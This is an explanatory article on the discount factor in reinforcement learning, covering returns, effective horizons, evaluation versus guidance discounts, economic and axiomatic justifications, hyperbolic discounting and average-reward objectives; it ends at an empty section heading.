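# The discount factor in reinforcement learning: part of the problem or a setting of the learner

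## Returns, discount factors and horizons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the program receives a number, called the reward, and it gradually learns to act in ways that increase its total reward. When adding up rewards, most reinforcement learning algorithms give less weight to those further in the future. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how quickly this weight shrinks. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power k.

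Researchers have long tested learning programs, or agents, on Atari 2600 games through a software interface named the Arcade Learning Environment. They score an agent on its undiscounted score, the total points it collects in a game, but train it to maximize a discounted sum, in which later points are worth less. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reported that agents generally get a higher undiscounted score when they maximize the discounted sum than when they maximize the undiscounted score directly. The claim appears in a footnote without figures, though three of the paper's authors had helped to create the benchmark. The mismatch between training and scoring is still standard practice. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) describes undiscounted score as the measure that Atari papers report,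 and notes that most agents optimize something else.

### The decision problem

The *agent* is the learning program, and the *environment* is whatever it interacts with. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, and the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state. In an Atari game, the state is the content of the console's memory, an action is one of at most 18 joystick and button inputs, and the reward is the points gained on that step. A *policy* is a rule that assigns each state either an action or a probability for each action.

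The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It lists the states, the actions, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

Authors differ on whether γ is part of the definition of an MDP. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, include it. Castro leaves it out but notes that many works include it. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, first states the agent's goal as maximizing the expected sum of rewards, without γ. If the definition includes γ, the MDP determines which policies are best. Otherwise, as Castro points out, when someone runs the same algorithm with two discount factors, it is unclear which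 of the two optimal policies is better.

The *return* is the sum of rewards from some moment on. In its discounted form, for an agent at time t, it is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The next reward counts as zero steps ahead, so it is not discounted. If the remaining rewards are 0, 0 and 10, and γ is 0.9, the return is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Working backwards gives the same number, because each return equals the next reward plus γ times the return after it. The return is 10 at the last step, 9 one step earlier and 8.1 at the start.

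Chance usually plays a part in the environment, the policy or both, so the return varies from one attempt to the next. The *value function* of a policy gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows that policy. It inherits the backward rule, which in this form is the *Bellman equation*:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma\, v_\pi(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s\right]$$

In words: the value of a state is the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. Many algorithms work with *action values* instead. The optimal action value q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards:

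$$q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} q^*(S_{t+1},a') \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\right]$$

An agent with the correct q\* would not need to plan. It could pick the action with the largest number in each state.

### How far ahead a given γ reaches

Discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9 describe very different problems, although the numbers are close. A reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value at γ = 0.99 and about 0.003% at γ = 0.9.

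The *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), is a common summary of roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. It equals the sum of all the discount weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, so it is also the return from a reward of 1 on every step forever.

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight at 10 steps | Weight at 100 steps | Weight at 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
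| 0.99 | 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.995 | 200 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is a timescale rather than a cut-off. With γ = 0.99 and a steady stream of equal rewards, about 37% of the return still comes from beyond step 100, and less than 1% from beyond step 500. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, use suitably loose wording: a γ below 1 amounts to dropping the effects of an action that arrive much more than 1/(1−γ) steps later.

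The table also shows why γ is awkward to tune by eye. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten steps to the horizon, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.995, a tenth of that change, adds a hundred. Some designers therefore specify a horizon instead. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which presents the learning algorithm DreamerV3, lists a "discount horizon" of 333 steps, or γ ≈ 0.997, and uses it for every benchmark. *XQCfD* (2026), on algorithms that start from existing data and policies, sets the effective horizon to a fifth of the episode length and then keeps γ between 0.95 and 0.995. An episode of 500 steps gives a horizon of 100 and γ = 0.99, so from the first step, a reward on the last step has a weight of about 0.7%.

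That rule is a hybrid because it takes the episode length from the task, but the task doesn't determine the fraction of one fifth.

At the lower limit, γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so the agent chooses the action with the highest expected immediate reward. This does no harm if actions don't affect later states, but otherwise the agent may give up a lot of later reward. At the upper limit, γ = 1, all rewards count equally and the return is their sum, which may not be well defined if the task never ends.

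*Episodic tasks* end and restart, as a game does when the player loses the last life. A plain sum over an episode has finitely many terms, so γ = 1 causes no trouble there as long as episodes do end. *Continuing tasks*, such as running a chemical plant, go on without end, and for them the plain sum may be infinite. The practical problem with an infinite sum is that it cannot rank policies. One policy that earns 1 per step and another that earns 2 per step both reach infinity, though the second is plainly better. With γ = 0.99 their returns are 100 and 200, and the ranking is back. (Average reward, the long-run reward per step, also ranks them and needs no γ.)

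A γ below 1 also makes the Bellman update a contraction, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as a mathematical benefit alongside finite returns. Suppose two guesses at the value function differ by at most 10 in any state. With γ = 0.9, applying the optimal Bellman equation once to each reduces the maximum difference to at most 9, then 8.1 after a second update, and so on towards zero. Repeated updates therefore lead to the same answer from any first guess. At γ = 0.99 the guaranteed reduction is only 1% per update, and at γ = 1 no reduction is guaranteed.

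### Learning from one's own estimates

Besides weighting rewards in the return, γ weights value estimates in most learning algorithms. These algorithms use *bootstrapping*, which moves the value estimate for a state towards the immediate reward plus γ times the estimate for the next state, so they can update before the full return is known.

Q-learning is the classic case. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the optimal action value for each state and action. After each step, in which the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and landed in state s′, it makes this update:

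$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The step size α sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. Suppose the current estimate for moving right is 5. The agent moves right and receives a reward of 1, and its highest estimate for any action in the new state is 10. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 5 to 10 and becomes 5.5.

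The agent observed only the 1 in that target; the 10 is an estimate. If the correct value for the next state is 6, the estimate is 4 too high, and 3.6 of that error passes into the target. With γ = 0.5, only 2 would have. The next time the agent updates a state before this one, part of the error moves back another step. So γ sets both how much weight distant rewards get and how strongly each estimate depends on other estimates that may be wrong. A designer who lowers γ changes both at once, and if the agent's score then goes up, the designer cannot tell from the score alone which change was responsible.

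### Two discount factors in one experiment

Jiang and colleagues give the two uses of the discount factor separate names, which removes much of the confusion. The *evaluation discount* is the one people use to judge the final policy. It is part of the problem, so the agent's designer may not change it. The *guidance discount* is the one the learner or planner uses internally, and it need not equal the evaluation discount. In the Atari case, the evaluation discount is 1 and the guidance discount is often about 0.99. The agent then optimizes a *proxy return*, a discounted sum that stands in for the return that determines its score.

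Jiang and colleagues then measure what the substitution costs. In their setting a planner does not know the true MDP, M. It has a model of it, M̂, estimated from data, and it computes the policy that would be best if M̂ were exact and the guidance discount γ were the right one. The *planning loss* is the value that this policy gives up:

$$\text{planning loss} = \max_s \left|\, V^{\pi^*}_{M,\,\gamma_{\text{eval}}}(s) - V^{\hat{\pi}}_{M,\,\gamma_{\text{eval}}}(s) \,\right|$$

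Here π\* is the best policy for the true MDP under the evaluation discount, and π̂ is the policy that the planner found. Both policies are evaluated in the true MDP with the evaluation discount, so the guidance discount affects the loss only through the policy it produced. The maximum is the loss in the worst state.

A guidance discount that differs from the evaluation discount causes planning loss only where it changes a choice. For example, an agent must choose between two paths. The short path gives a reward of 1 immediately and ends. The long path gives nothing for ten steps, then gives a reward of 2 and ends. With an evaluation discount of 0.99, the long path is worth 2 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 1.81 and is the right choice. A planner with an exact model and a guidance discount of 0.9 values the long path at about 0.70 and takes the short one, for a planning loss of 0.81. With a guidance discount of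 0.95, it values the long path at about 1.20, which is far too low but still above 1, so it takes the long path and the planning loss is zero.

With an exact model, a lower guidance discount can save computation but can never improve the policy. Jiang and colleagues found that it can improve the policy when the model is estimated from limited data, which they attribute to less overfitting.

van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, draw the same line in other words. Their *performance metric* is what people score the policy on, usually the undiscounted sum over a fixed number of steps. Their *learning metric* is what the agent optimizes, an endless discounted sum. They define a "metric gap" as the difference in performance between the best policy for the one and the best policy for the other. This is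 close to planning loss but narrower, since it assumes that the agent finds the best policy for its learning metric. Errors from limited data or poor estimates do not enter.

They also justify such a mismatch on the grounds that a policy based only on the state is considerably easier to learn, which has little to do with the future being worth less. When a game stops after a fixed number of steps, the best action depends on how many steps remain, since a distant bonus is worth chasing early on but not near the end. The best policy for the true score may therefore need a different rule for each time step, whereas an infinite discounted sum always has a best policy that depends only on the state.

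Other authors have taken the separation further. Schulman and colleagues define their problem without a discount and introduce γ as a parameter of the algorithm, where it makes the estimates less noisy but adds some bias. Castro asks that papers report the training and evaluation discounts separately and use the same evaluation discount for all the algorithms they compare.

Economists treat the discount factor as part of a person's preferences, a willingness to trade the present for the future. In reinforcement learning, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it is often a tuning parameter that the user chooses. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) write in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that people nevertheless often consider it "a property of the problem rather than a tunable parameter", because discounting is part of the traditional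 MDP formulation. Sometimes they are right, as when inflation erodes a payment. But designers also use a constant γ below 1 to make learning simpler in episodic tasks where the agent should maximize the undiscounted return. Citing Machado and colleagues, Hessel and colleagues add that the agent often gets a higher undiscounted return that way. It remains to explain when γ belongs to the task and, when it does not, why optimizing a discounted return should work better than optimizing the undiscounted return directly.

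## When the discount factor is part of the problem

When rewards are payments of money, a designer can calculate the discount factor from an interest rate. At 5% a year, 100 in the bank today becomes 105 next year, so a payment of 105 next year is worth 100 now, and γ is 1/1.05 ≈ 0.952 per year. Inflation also reduces the value of a fixed payment that arrives later. If prices rise by 3% a year, 100 buys about 3% less for each year of delay. Market interest rates usually include expected inflation already, so a designer who also discounts for inflation counts it twice.

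This reading assumes that the reward is money and that someone can borrow and lend it at the quoted rate. Atari points, for example, can't be borrowed or lent. Even in finance, the γ implied by interest rates is rarely close to the values practitioners use. An agent that decides once a day and faces 5% annual interest should have a γ of about 0.99987. The common setting of 0.99, applied daily, corresponds to an interest rate of about 3,800% a year.

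In a footnote to *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz warned against confusing the market interest rate with the weight that a person gives to future satisfaction. Someone may care equally about every year of their life and still want interest on a loan, because they expect to be richer later, when extra money will matter less to them. An interest rate therefore justifies discounting money, but if the reward stands for well-being or for the success of a task, γ needs another justification.

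### Survival

Part of an interest rate compensates the lender for risk. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* points out that a lender should ask for a rate that matches the borrower's chance of default. Risk alone is enough to produce a discount on rewards of any kind.

Suppose that a task has no discounting, but that it may stop at any moment. The agent receives the next reward for certain. After each reward the task continues with probability γ and stops for good with probability 1−γ. To receive the reward k steps ahead, the agent has to survive k of these draws in a row, which happens with probability γ to the power k. If N is the number of rewards that the agent receives before the task stops, its expected total is

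$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} R_{t+k+1}\right] = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \Pr(N>k)\,\mathbb{E}[R_{t+k+1}] = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\,\mathbb{E}[R_{t+k+1}]$$

The right-hand side is the expected discounted return of a task that never stops in this way. With rewards of 0, 0 and 10 and γ = 0.9, the agent has an 81% chance of reaching the 10, so its expected return is 8.1, the same as the discounted return calculated earlier. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is then the average number of rewards before the task stops.

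Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, state the equality for every policy, state and action, so the two tasks rank all policies in the same order. They see a practical use for the equality when a designer trains an agent in a safe simulator and then deploys it where something may end its work early, because discounting during training prepares the agent for a risk that was absent from the simulator.

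However, this interpretation requires the chance of stopping to be known, the same at every step and independent of what the agent does. A robot that drives carefully breaks down less often than one that drives fast, and a single γ cannot express that difference. The risk must also be missing from the transition probabilities, or the designer counts it twice. An Atari game, for example, already ends when the player loses the last life, and has no additional 1% chance of ending at each decision. Finally, the equality covers only the average, so a certain 8.1 and an 81% chance of 10 are equally good only for someone who is neutral towards risk.

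### Preferences that stay consistent over time

A person may also simply prefer rewards sooner. Then γ describes that preference, but this doesn't explain why the person should discount rewards by a constant factor per step.

Strotz considered someone who plans their spending over several years and may revise the plan later. In his example, they decide in 1956 how to divide their money between 1957 and 1958. Let d(t) be the weight they give to satisfaction t years away. In 1956 the two years have weights d(1) and d(2). In 1957 they have weights d(0) and d(1), because both are now a year closer. The person will keep to the plan only if the ratio of the two weights stays the same, so d(2)/d(1) must equal d(1)/d(0). For this to hold at all dates, d(t) must be a constant raised to the power t, which means discounting at a constant rate. Strotz proved that this is necessary and sufficient for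 keeping to the plan when the discount depends only on how far away a date is.

This supports the exponential form of discounting but not any particular value of γ. A person with γ = 0.5 keeps to their plans as faithfully as one with γ = 0.99. Strotz also had not yet found a reason why people should discount exponentially, and he went on to look for one.

Tjalling Koopmans reached a similar place from axioms. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few simple postulates about preferences over endless streams of consumption imply impatience, at least for broad classes of streams. His analysis had technical gaps, which Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, closed. Two of the axioms do most of the work:

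- Trade-offs between today and tomorrow do not depend on what comes later.
- If two streams begin with the same item, dropping that item and moving everything else one period forward does not change which stream is better. This axiom is called *stationarity*.

These axioms, together with conditions on continuity and on the influence of the very distant future, hold exactly when a person ranks streams by discounted utility. The discount factor γ is unique and lies strictly between 0 and 1. On this account, γ is a fact about the person that an observer could in principle infer from their choices.

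According to Bleichrodt and colleagues, stationarity is the condition that matters most empirically, and researchers use its violations as evidence against the whole model. It is also less compelling than consistency over time. *Time consistency and stationarity* gives the case of a person who has a special wish for wine on day 10. The preference depends on the date, so it violates stationarity, yet the person never disagrees with their later self about it. Experiments also find time consistency without stationarity. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, found that at least half of the subjects made time-consistent choices, but only three-quarters of those subjects made stationary ones.

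A designer of learning agents can handle the wine example without changing γ, by putting the date in the state and the wish for wine in the reward. Strotz's own model separates the two in the same way, since satisfaction may depend on the calendar date but the discount depends only on how far away that date is.

### What seven axioms leave open

Koopmans-style axioms concern fixed streams of consumption, whereas an agent in a Markov decision process faces chance events and keeps making choices. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) therefore asks what rationality requires in that setting. He defines preferences over *prospects*, each a starting state paired with a policy to follow from there.

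Four of his seven axioms are the standard ones behind expected utility. The other three concern planning. An agent should be indifferent between two policies that lead to identical behaviour from where it starts. Its ranking of plans for the next step should be the same before and after it takes the current action. And if it follows one policy for n steps and another policy afterwards, the second policy should matter less and less as n grows. From these axioms Pitis derives a relation that resembles the Bellman equation:

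$$U(s, a\Pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\left[U(s',\Pi)\right]$$

Here U(s, aΠ) is the utility of taking action a in state s and then following policy Π. The function Γ(s, a) replaces the constant γ and may vary with the state and action. It may exceed 1 for some state-action pairs, as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

Pitis illustrates the need for this freedom with an endless walk along a cliff that has three parallel paths. The walker can jump down a level but cannot climb back. Staying on the high path forever has a utility of 50, staying on the middle path 0, and staying on the low path 100. Pitis also assigns utilities to four plans that involve jumping. He looks for rewards that reproduce the best plans in a model with three states and γ = 0.9. In the resulting model, the high path has a value of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. No other constant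 γ below 1 fixes this, although the original utilities satisfy all seven axioms.

A further theorem limits the damage and makes γ harder to pin down. Let U\* be the utility of acting as well as possible. For any constant γ below 1, a designer can set the rewards to

$$R(s,a) = U^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[U^*(s')\right]$$

and obtain an ordinary discounted problem with the same optimal policy and the same optimal values. So if only the best policy matters, and the designer may rewrite the rewards, any γ will do. The rankings of worse policies can still come out wrong, as they do on the cliff. That matters because learning agents seldom find the best policy.

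One might object that nobody can report preferences of this kind. Pitis concedes that prospects are hard to compare empirically, since an agent only chooses between prospects that start from the same state. The reports would also have to be very precise, because raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant endless reward by over 10%, and few people could say which value describes them.

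### Discounts attached to transitions

Martha White had earlier proposed a varying discount for practical reasons. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) moves the rewards from the Markov decision process to a separate task, which also includes a discount γ(s, a, s′) for each transition, the set of permitted policies and a measure of how much each state matters. The agent weights a later reward by the product of the discounts for all the transitions leading to it.

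This method lets an episode end without a special final state. The designer sets γ to 0 on the transition from the last state back to the start. Rewards after that transition then add nothing to the return of the episode that ended, and the agent continues into the next episode. In such a task, the discounts of 1 within an episode and 0 at its end are as much part of the specification as the rewards.

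White's main demonstration, in which a taxi must pick up and deliver a passenger, is less clear-cut. Most steps carry a penalty of 1, and there is an extra penalty for turning, doubled when the passenger is aboard. The discount is 0.99 except at pickup, where White varies it. With a discount of 0 at pickup, the taxi reaches the passenger with as few turns as possible, but ends up facing the wrong way and collects a total reward of −8. With 0.1, the penalties after pickup still count a little, so the taxi approaches from a better direction and collects −7.7.

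But picking up the passenger doesn't actually make later costs a tenth as important. White judges the resulting routes by total reward, and recommends such subtasks partly to improve learning. So the 0.1 is a guidance discount, even though it appears in the task specification. Other state-dependent discounts are part of the learner from the start, such as the one *AdaGamma* (2026) uses for temporal adaptation.

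Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, derive the transition-based discount from axioms. They start from a person's preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories. Under their new axiom, if future A is better than future B by some amount, then "transition t followed by A" must be better than "t followed by B" by γ(t) times that amount. With γ(t) = 0.9, a difference of 10 shrinks to 9. With γ(t) = 1, the person doesn't mind which of the two futures t delays.

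Given this axiom and the usual ones for expected utility, they prove that a reward function and a discount function exist that reproduce the preferences:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here t · h is the history h with the transition t placed in front. The converse holds too. The rewards are unique up to a change of scale, and γ(t) is whatever function satisfies the axiom, so the preferences determine whether the objective is discounted, episodic or an average reward. Bowling and colleagues keep γ(t) between 0 and 1, unlike Pitis. If γ(t) can be any non-negative number, their axiom reduces to the simpler requirement that putting the same transition in front of two futures never changes which one is better.

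They also consider a designer who holds the preferences while a separate agent does the learning. The designer can multiply each reward by its discount before the agent receives it, and the agent then only adds up the rewards. A task can therefore include a discount that isn't in the agent's settings.

### Uncertain risk and hyperbolic discounting

People and animals often do not discount at a constant rate. Fedus and colleagues describe a stranger who offers 1 million dollars today or 1.1 million tomorrow. Many people take the 1 million today. If the choice is between 1 million in 365 days and 1.1 million in 366, many of the same people would wait the extra day. Exponential discounting cannot produce this *preference reversal*, because a one-day delay multiplies the value by the same γ whenever it occurs.

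Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward at time t the weight 1/(1+kt), can produce this switch in preference. With k = 0.2 per day, the 1.1 million tomorrow is worth 1.1/1.2 ≈ 0.92 million today, so the person takes the million. When the payments are a year away, the weights are 1/74 and 1/74.2, which are so close that the person waits the extra day for 10% more. The preference switches when the earlier payment is five days away.

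Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, explained this pattern by uncertainty about risk. Call the risk of losing the reward per unit of time the *hazard rate*, λ. If λ is known and constant, the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt), which is ordinary discounting with γ = e^(−λ). Now suppose that the person doesn't know λ and gives it an exponential prior with mean k, so that small hazards are more likely than large ones. The chance of survival is then an average over all possible hazards:

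$$\int_0^\infty \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{k}e^{-\lambda/k}}_{\text{prior}}\;\underbrace{e^{-\lambda t}}_{\text{survival}}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{1/k + t} = \frac{1}{1+kt}$$

*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* notes that this account does not involve a dislike of waiting. If the hazard is uncertain with a mean of 5% per step, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of about 17%, compared with 0.7% if the hazard is known to be exactly 5%. The weight is higher under uncertainty because the hazard might be much lower than 5%.

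Uncertainty about the hazard does not by itself make anyone break their plans. Surviving for t steps is evidence that the hazard is low, so the person's expected hazard falls from k to k/(1+kt). After 365 safe days with k = 0.2, it is about 0.3% per day, so they still wait for the extra 10%. They change their plan only if they reset their expected hazard to k each morning, as if they had learned nothing.

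Fedus and colleagues built an agent that discounts hyperbolically by learning values for many constant discount factors at once and taking a weighted sum. They tested it on Pathworld, a small problem in which the agent chooses among several paths, with larger rewards on longer paths. A hidden hazard, redrawn each episode, may kill the agent on the way. When the agent's prior matched the true distribution of hazards, its value estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single γ. When the hazards instead came from a uniform distribution, the two errors were close, at 0.235 and 0.266.

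On Atari, the agent beat Rainbow, a strong standard agent, in 14 of 19 games. But a version that learned the same set of values and then acted on ordinary exponentially discounted ones did about as well. The gain seems to have come from learning values for several horizons at once, so it isn't evidence that Atari games have a hyperbolic discount built in.

Pathworld also avoids a difficulty, because its agent makes only one decision, at time zero. In a longer task, an agent whose policy depends only on the state treats every step as time zero, which makes its preferences inconsistent over time. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, remove this inconsistency by letting the policy depend on time. With k = 1, the factor between one step and the next is 1/2 at the start and 10/11 nine steps later, so the agent has to know how much time has passed. On 50 Atari games, their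 time-consistent agent did better than the inconsistent version in 39, with a median improvement of 18%. Both agents used the same hyperbolic discount, so the result supports pursuing such an objective consistently once someone has chosen it, but isn't evidence for choosing it.

An agent's best choice can depend on its attitude to risk as well as its discount function. In a small grid, an agent committed to one of six targets that differed in distance and in how much their payoff varied. Each combination of three attitudes to risk and two discount functions had a different best target. Replacing exponential with hyperbolic discounting made a nearer target best for the risk-neutral agent and farther targets best for the two risk-averse agents. A designer who wants γ to represent somebody's preferences therefore also has to know that person's attitude to risk.

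### Frames, seconds and lives

If γ describes the world, it has a unit. Interest accrues per year and machines break down per hour of use, whatever the rate at which an agent makes decisions. Pitis compares this to the difference between annual and monthly interest rates. When the designer changes the length of a time step from Δ to Δ′, the discount factor has to change with it:

$$\gamma' = \gamma^{\,\Delta'/\Delta}$$

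Atari agents commonly choose an action and repeat it for four frames. With γ = 0.99 per decision, the equivalent discount per frame is 0.99 to the power 1/4, or about 0.9975. The effective horizon is 100 decisions in one unit and about 400 frames in the other, or nearly seven seconds of play at 60 frames per second. (An exact match would also discount slightly within each group of four frames, by less than 1%.)

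Suppose the designer now lets the agent act on every frame but leaves γ at 0.99. The horizon shrinks to 100 frames, under two seconds, and the weight on a reward ten seconds away falls from 22% to 0.24%. If 0.99 had stood for a real hazard or interest rate, changing a control setting would have quadrupled that rate. A designer who is content to leave γ at 0.99, or who simply retunes it, is treating it as part of the learner.

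Lives in Atari games are a harder case. In many games the player has several lives, and the score counts points from all of them. But some designers end the return during training whenever the agent loses a life. In White's notation, they set γ to 0 on that transition. This setting looks like a fact about the game, since losing a life is a real event that the player wants to avoid.

But the game and its scoring continue after a life is lost. Suppose an agent can either collect a safe 50 points and then lose its life, or lose it while opening a door that lets the next life earn an extra 300. Opening the door is better for the total score, but a return that ends with the current life favours the 50 points. If nothing carries over between lives, both returns may well favour the same choice, and ending the return early can help the agent learn that losing a life is bad. Even then, it is a hint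 to the learner rather than part of the problem. When the agent loses its last life, γ = 0 is correct because no more points can follow.

### A test for the designer

In cases like these, one can ask whoever set the task whether they would accept the new ranking of policies if γ changed and the rewards stayed the same. The rewards have to stay the same because, by Pitis's theorem, a designer who is free to change them can preserve the best policy under any constant γ below 1.

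In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after ten steps, the later reward is better with γ = 0.95 and the immediate one is better with γ = 0.9. If γ fell because an investor's interest rate rose, the investor would accept the new ranking, because the better investment has changed and γ is part of the problem. Someone who scores a game by total points would treat γ as a setting of the learner and reject the new ranking, since 2 points are more than 1 whatever the agent's settings.

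A discount factor can come partly from the problem and partly from the designer's choice. Suppose that a delivery robot has a 0.1% chance of breaking down at each step, that its simulator leaves breakdowns out, and that its designer trains it with γ = 0.99. The owner would accept a ranking of policies based on an evaluation discount of γ = 0.999, which reflects the real risk and gives an effective horizon of 1,000 steps. The designer chose to shorten that horizon to 100 steps, and needs to justify the choice by how the robot learns.

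## Continuing tasks, where the discount factor can drop out of the objective

Suppose a program controls the cooling of a data centre. The task has no end, the rewards earn no interest, and nothing outside the program's control is likely to stop it, so none of the reasons for treating γ as part of the problem applies. Designers usually discount anyway because the plain sum of rewards is infinite, but they could judge policies by average reward instead. Averaging each policy's discounted values over the states it visits ranks policies in the same order as average reward does, whatever the value of γ.

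### The averaging identity

Under a policy π, let d(s) be the long-run share of steps spent in state s, r(s) the expected next reward there, and P(s′|s) the probability of moving from s to s′. The policy's average reward, r(π), is the sum of d(s) r(s) over all states. In the long run, the share of steps spent in a state equals the share of steps on which the agent arrives there, so the sum of d(s) P(s′|s) over s is d(s′).

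Now average the discounted values with the weights d(s), and replace each value by the right-hand side of its Bellman equation:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\sum_s d(s)\,v_\pi(s) &= \sum_s d(s)\Big[r(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s)\,v_\pi(s')\Big]\\
&= r(\pi)+\gamma\sum_{s'}v_\pi(s')\sum_s d(s)P(s'|s)\\
&= r(\pi)+\gamma\sum_{s'}d(s')\,v_\pi(s')
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line uses the definition of average reward and swaps the order of the sums. The third uses the fact about arrivals. The same average now stands on both sides, so collecting it on the left gives

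$$\sum_s d(s)\,v_\pi(s)=\frac{r(\pi)}{1-\gamma}$$

Every policy's average reward is multiplied by the same number, so changing γ rescales the objective without changing how policies rank. The result appears in section 10.4 of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018). Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, trace it to Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994).

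The identity holds because the expected reward is the same on every future step if the agent starts in a state drawn from those it normally visits. The weighting of the steps therefore makes no difference, as long as the weights are fixed and have a finite sum. The identity fails for hyperbolic weights, whose sum is infinite, and for discounts that vary with the state, such as White's.

### Two loops

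An agent stands at a junction between two loops, each five steps long. The left loop pays 1 on its first step and the right loop pays 2 on its fifth. The average rewards are 0.2 and 0.4, so the agent should always go right. Its discounted values at the junction are

$$v_{\text{left}}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^5},\qquad v_{\text{right}}=\frac{2\gamma^4}{1-\gamma^5}$$

Right has the higher value only if γ⁴ > 1/2, so γ must exceed about 0.841. With γ = 0.8, Q-learning would settle on the left loop and get half the reward it could.

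This looks like a contradiction, because the identity says that γ cannot change the ranking. The values at γ = 0.5 show what happens:

| Policy | Value at the junction | Values at the next four states | Average over visited states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1.03 | 0.06, 0.13, 0.26, 0.52 | 0.4 |
| Always right | 0.13 | 0.26, 0.52, 1.03, 2.06 | 0.8 |

The averages match the identity, at 0.2/0.5 and 0.4/0.5. But Q-learning picks the action with the largest value in each state rather than maximizing this average, and at the junction that action is left. "Always left" also has the higher value in every state of the right loop. Just before the reward of 2, for example, its value is 2.52, compared with 2.06 for "always right", because the agent would turn left afterwards. These high values don't count toward the average for "always left", because that policy never visits the right loop.

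Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) give this example in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*. They conclude that γ is more than a tuning parameter for algorithms of this kind, because it changes which problem the algorithm solves.

### Discounting with function approximation

Their main argument is about what "best policy" means. An optimization problem needs a set of candidates and a single number that scores each one. Discounting gives each policy a separate value for every state, and the usual definition calls a policy optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Many pairs of policies cannot be ranked this way because each has the higher value in some states.

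If the agent can store a separate action for every state in a table, this does no harm, because at least one policy is best in every state. Large problems do not fit in a table, so agents use *function approximation*, typically a neural network with far fewer parameters than there are states. Such an agent can represent only some policies, and the best one is usually not among them.

Suppose a network cannot tell two states X and Y apart, so it must choose the same action in both. Always choosing action a gives values of 10 in X and 2 in Y, while always choosing b gives 4 in X and 6 in Y. A table could store a for X and b for Y and beat both policies. The network must use one of the two, and neither is better under the usual definition.

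To get a single score, one has to weight the states. Naik and colleagues consider several ways of doing so:

- Weighting the states by how often the policy visits them gives average reward, by the identity. If the agent spends 10% of its steps in X when it chooses a, and half of them when it chooses b, the scores are 2.8 and 5, so b is better.
- Weighting the start states scores the agent on the beginning of its life. If it always starts in X, a wins by 10 to 4.
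- Other fixed weights are possible, but somebody has to choose them, and the agent is then working on a different task from the one it is in.
- Letting γ approach 1 gives average reward again, whatever the weights.

The paper's title is stronger than this argument supports. Weighting the start states defines a proper optimization problem, and Dewanto and Gallagher write the objective of discounted policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters directly, this way. Naik and colleagues reject this weighting because a continuing agent may never see its start states again, so they see no reason to treat those states specially. Their objection is a judgement about what the designer wants. It is convincing for the cooling program, but an investor who faces a real interest rate cares about the discounted value from today's state, so the start state is the right one to weight in that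 case.

Using a table removes the ranking problem, but γ can still lead the agent to make the wrong choice. The two loops have only nine states in total, which fit easily in a table, yet an agent with γ = 0.8 still chooses the wrong loop.

### What average reward leaves out

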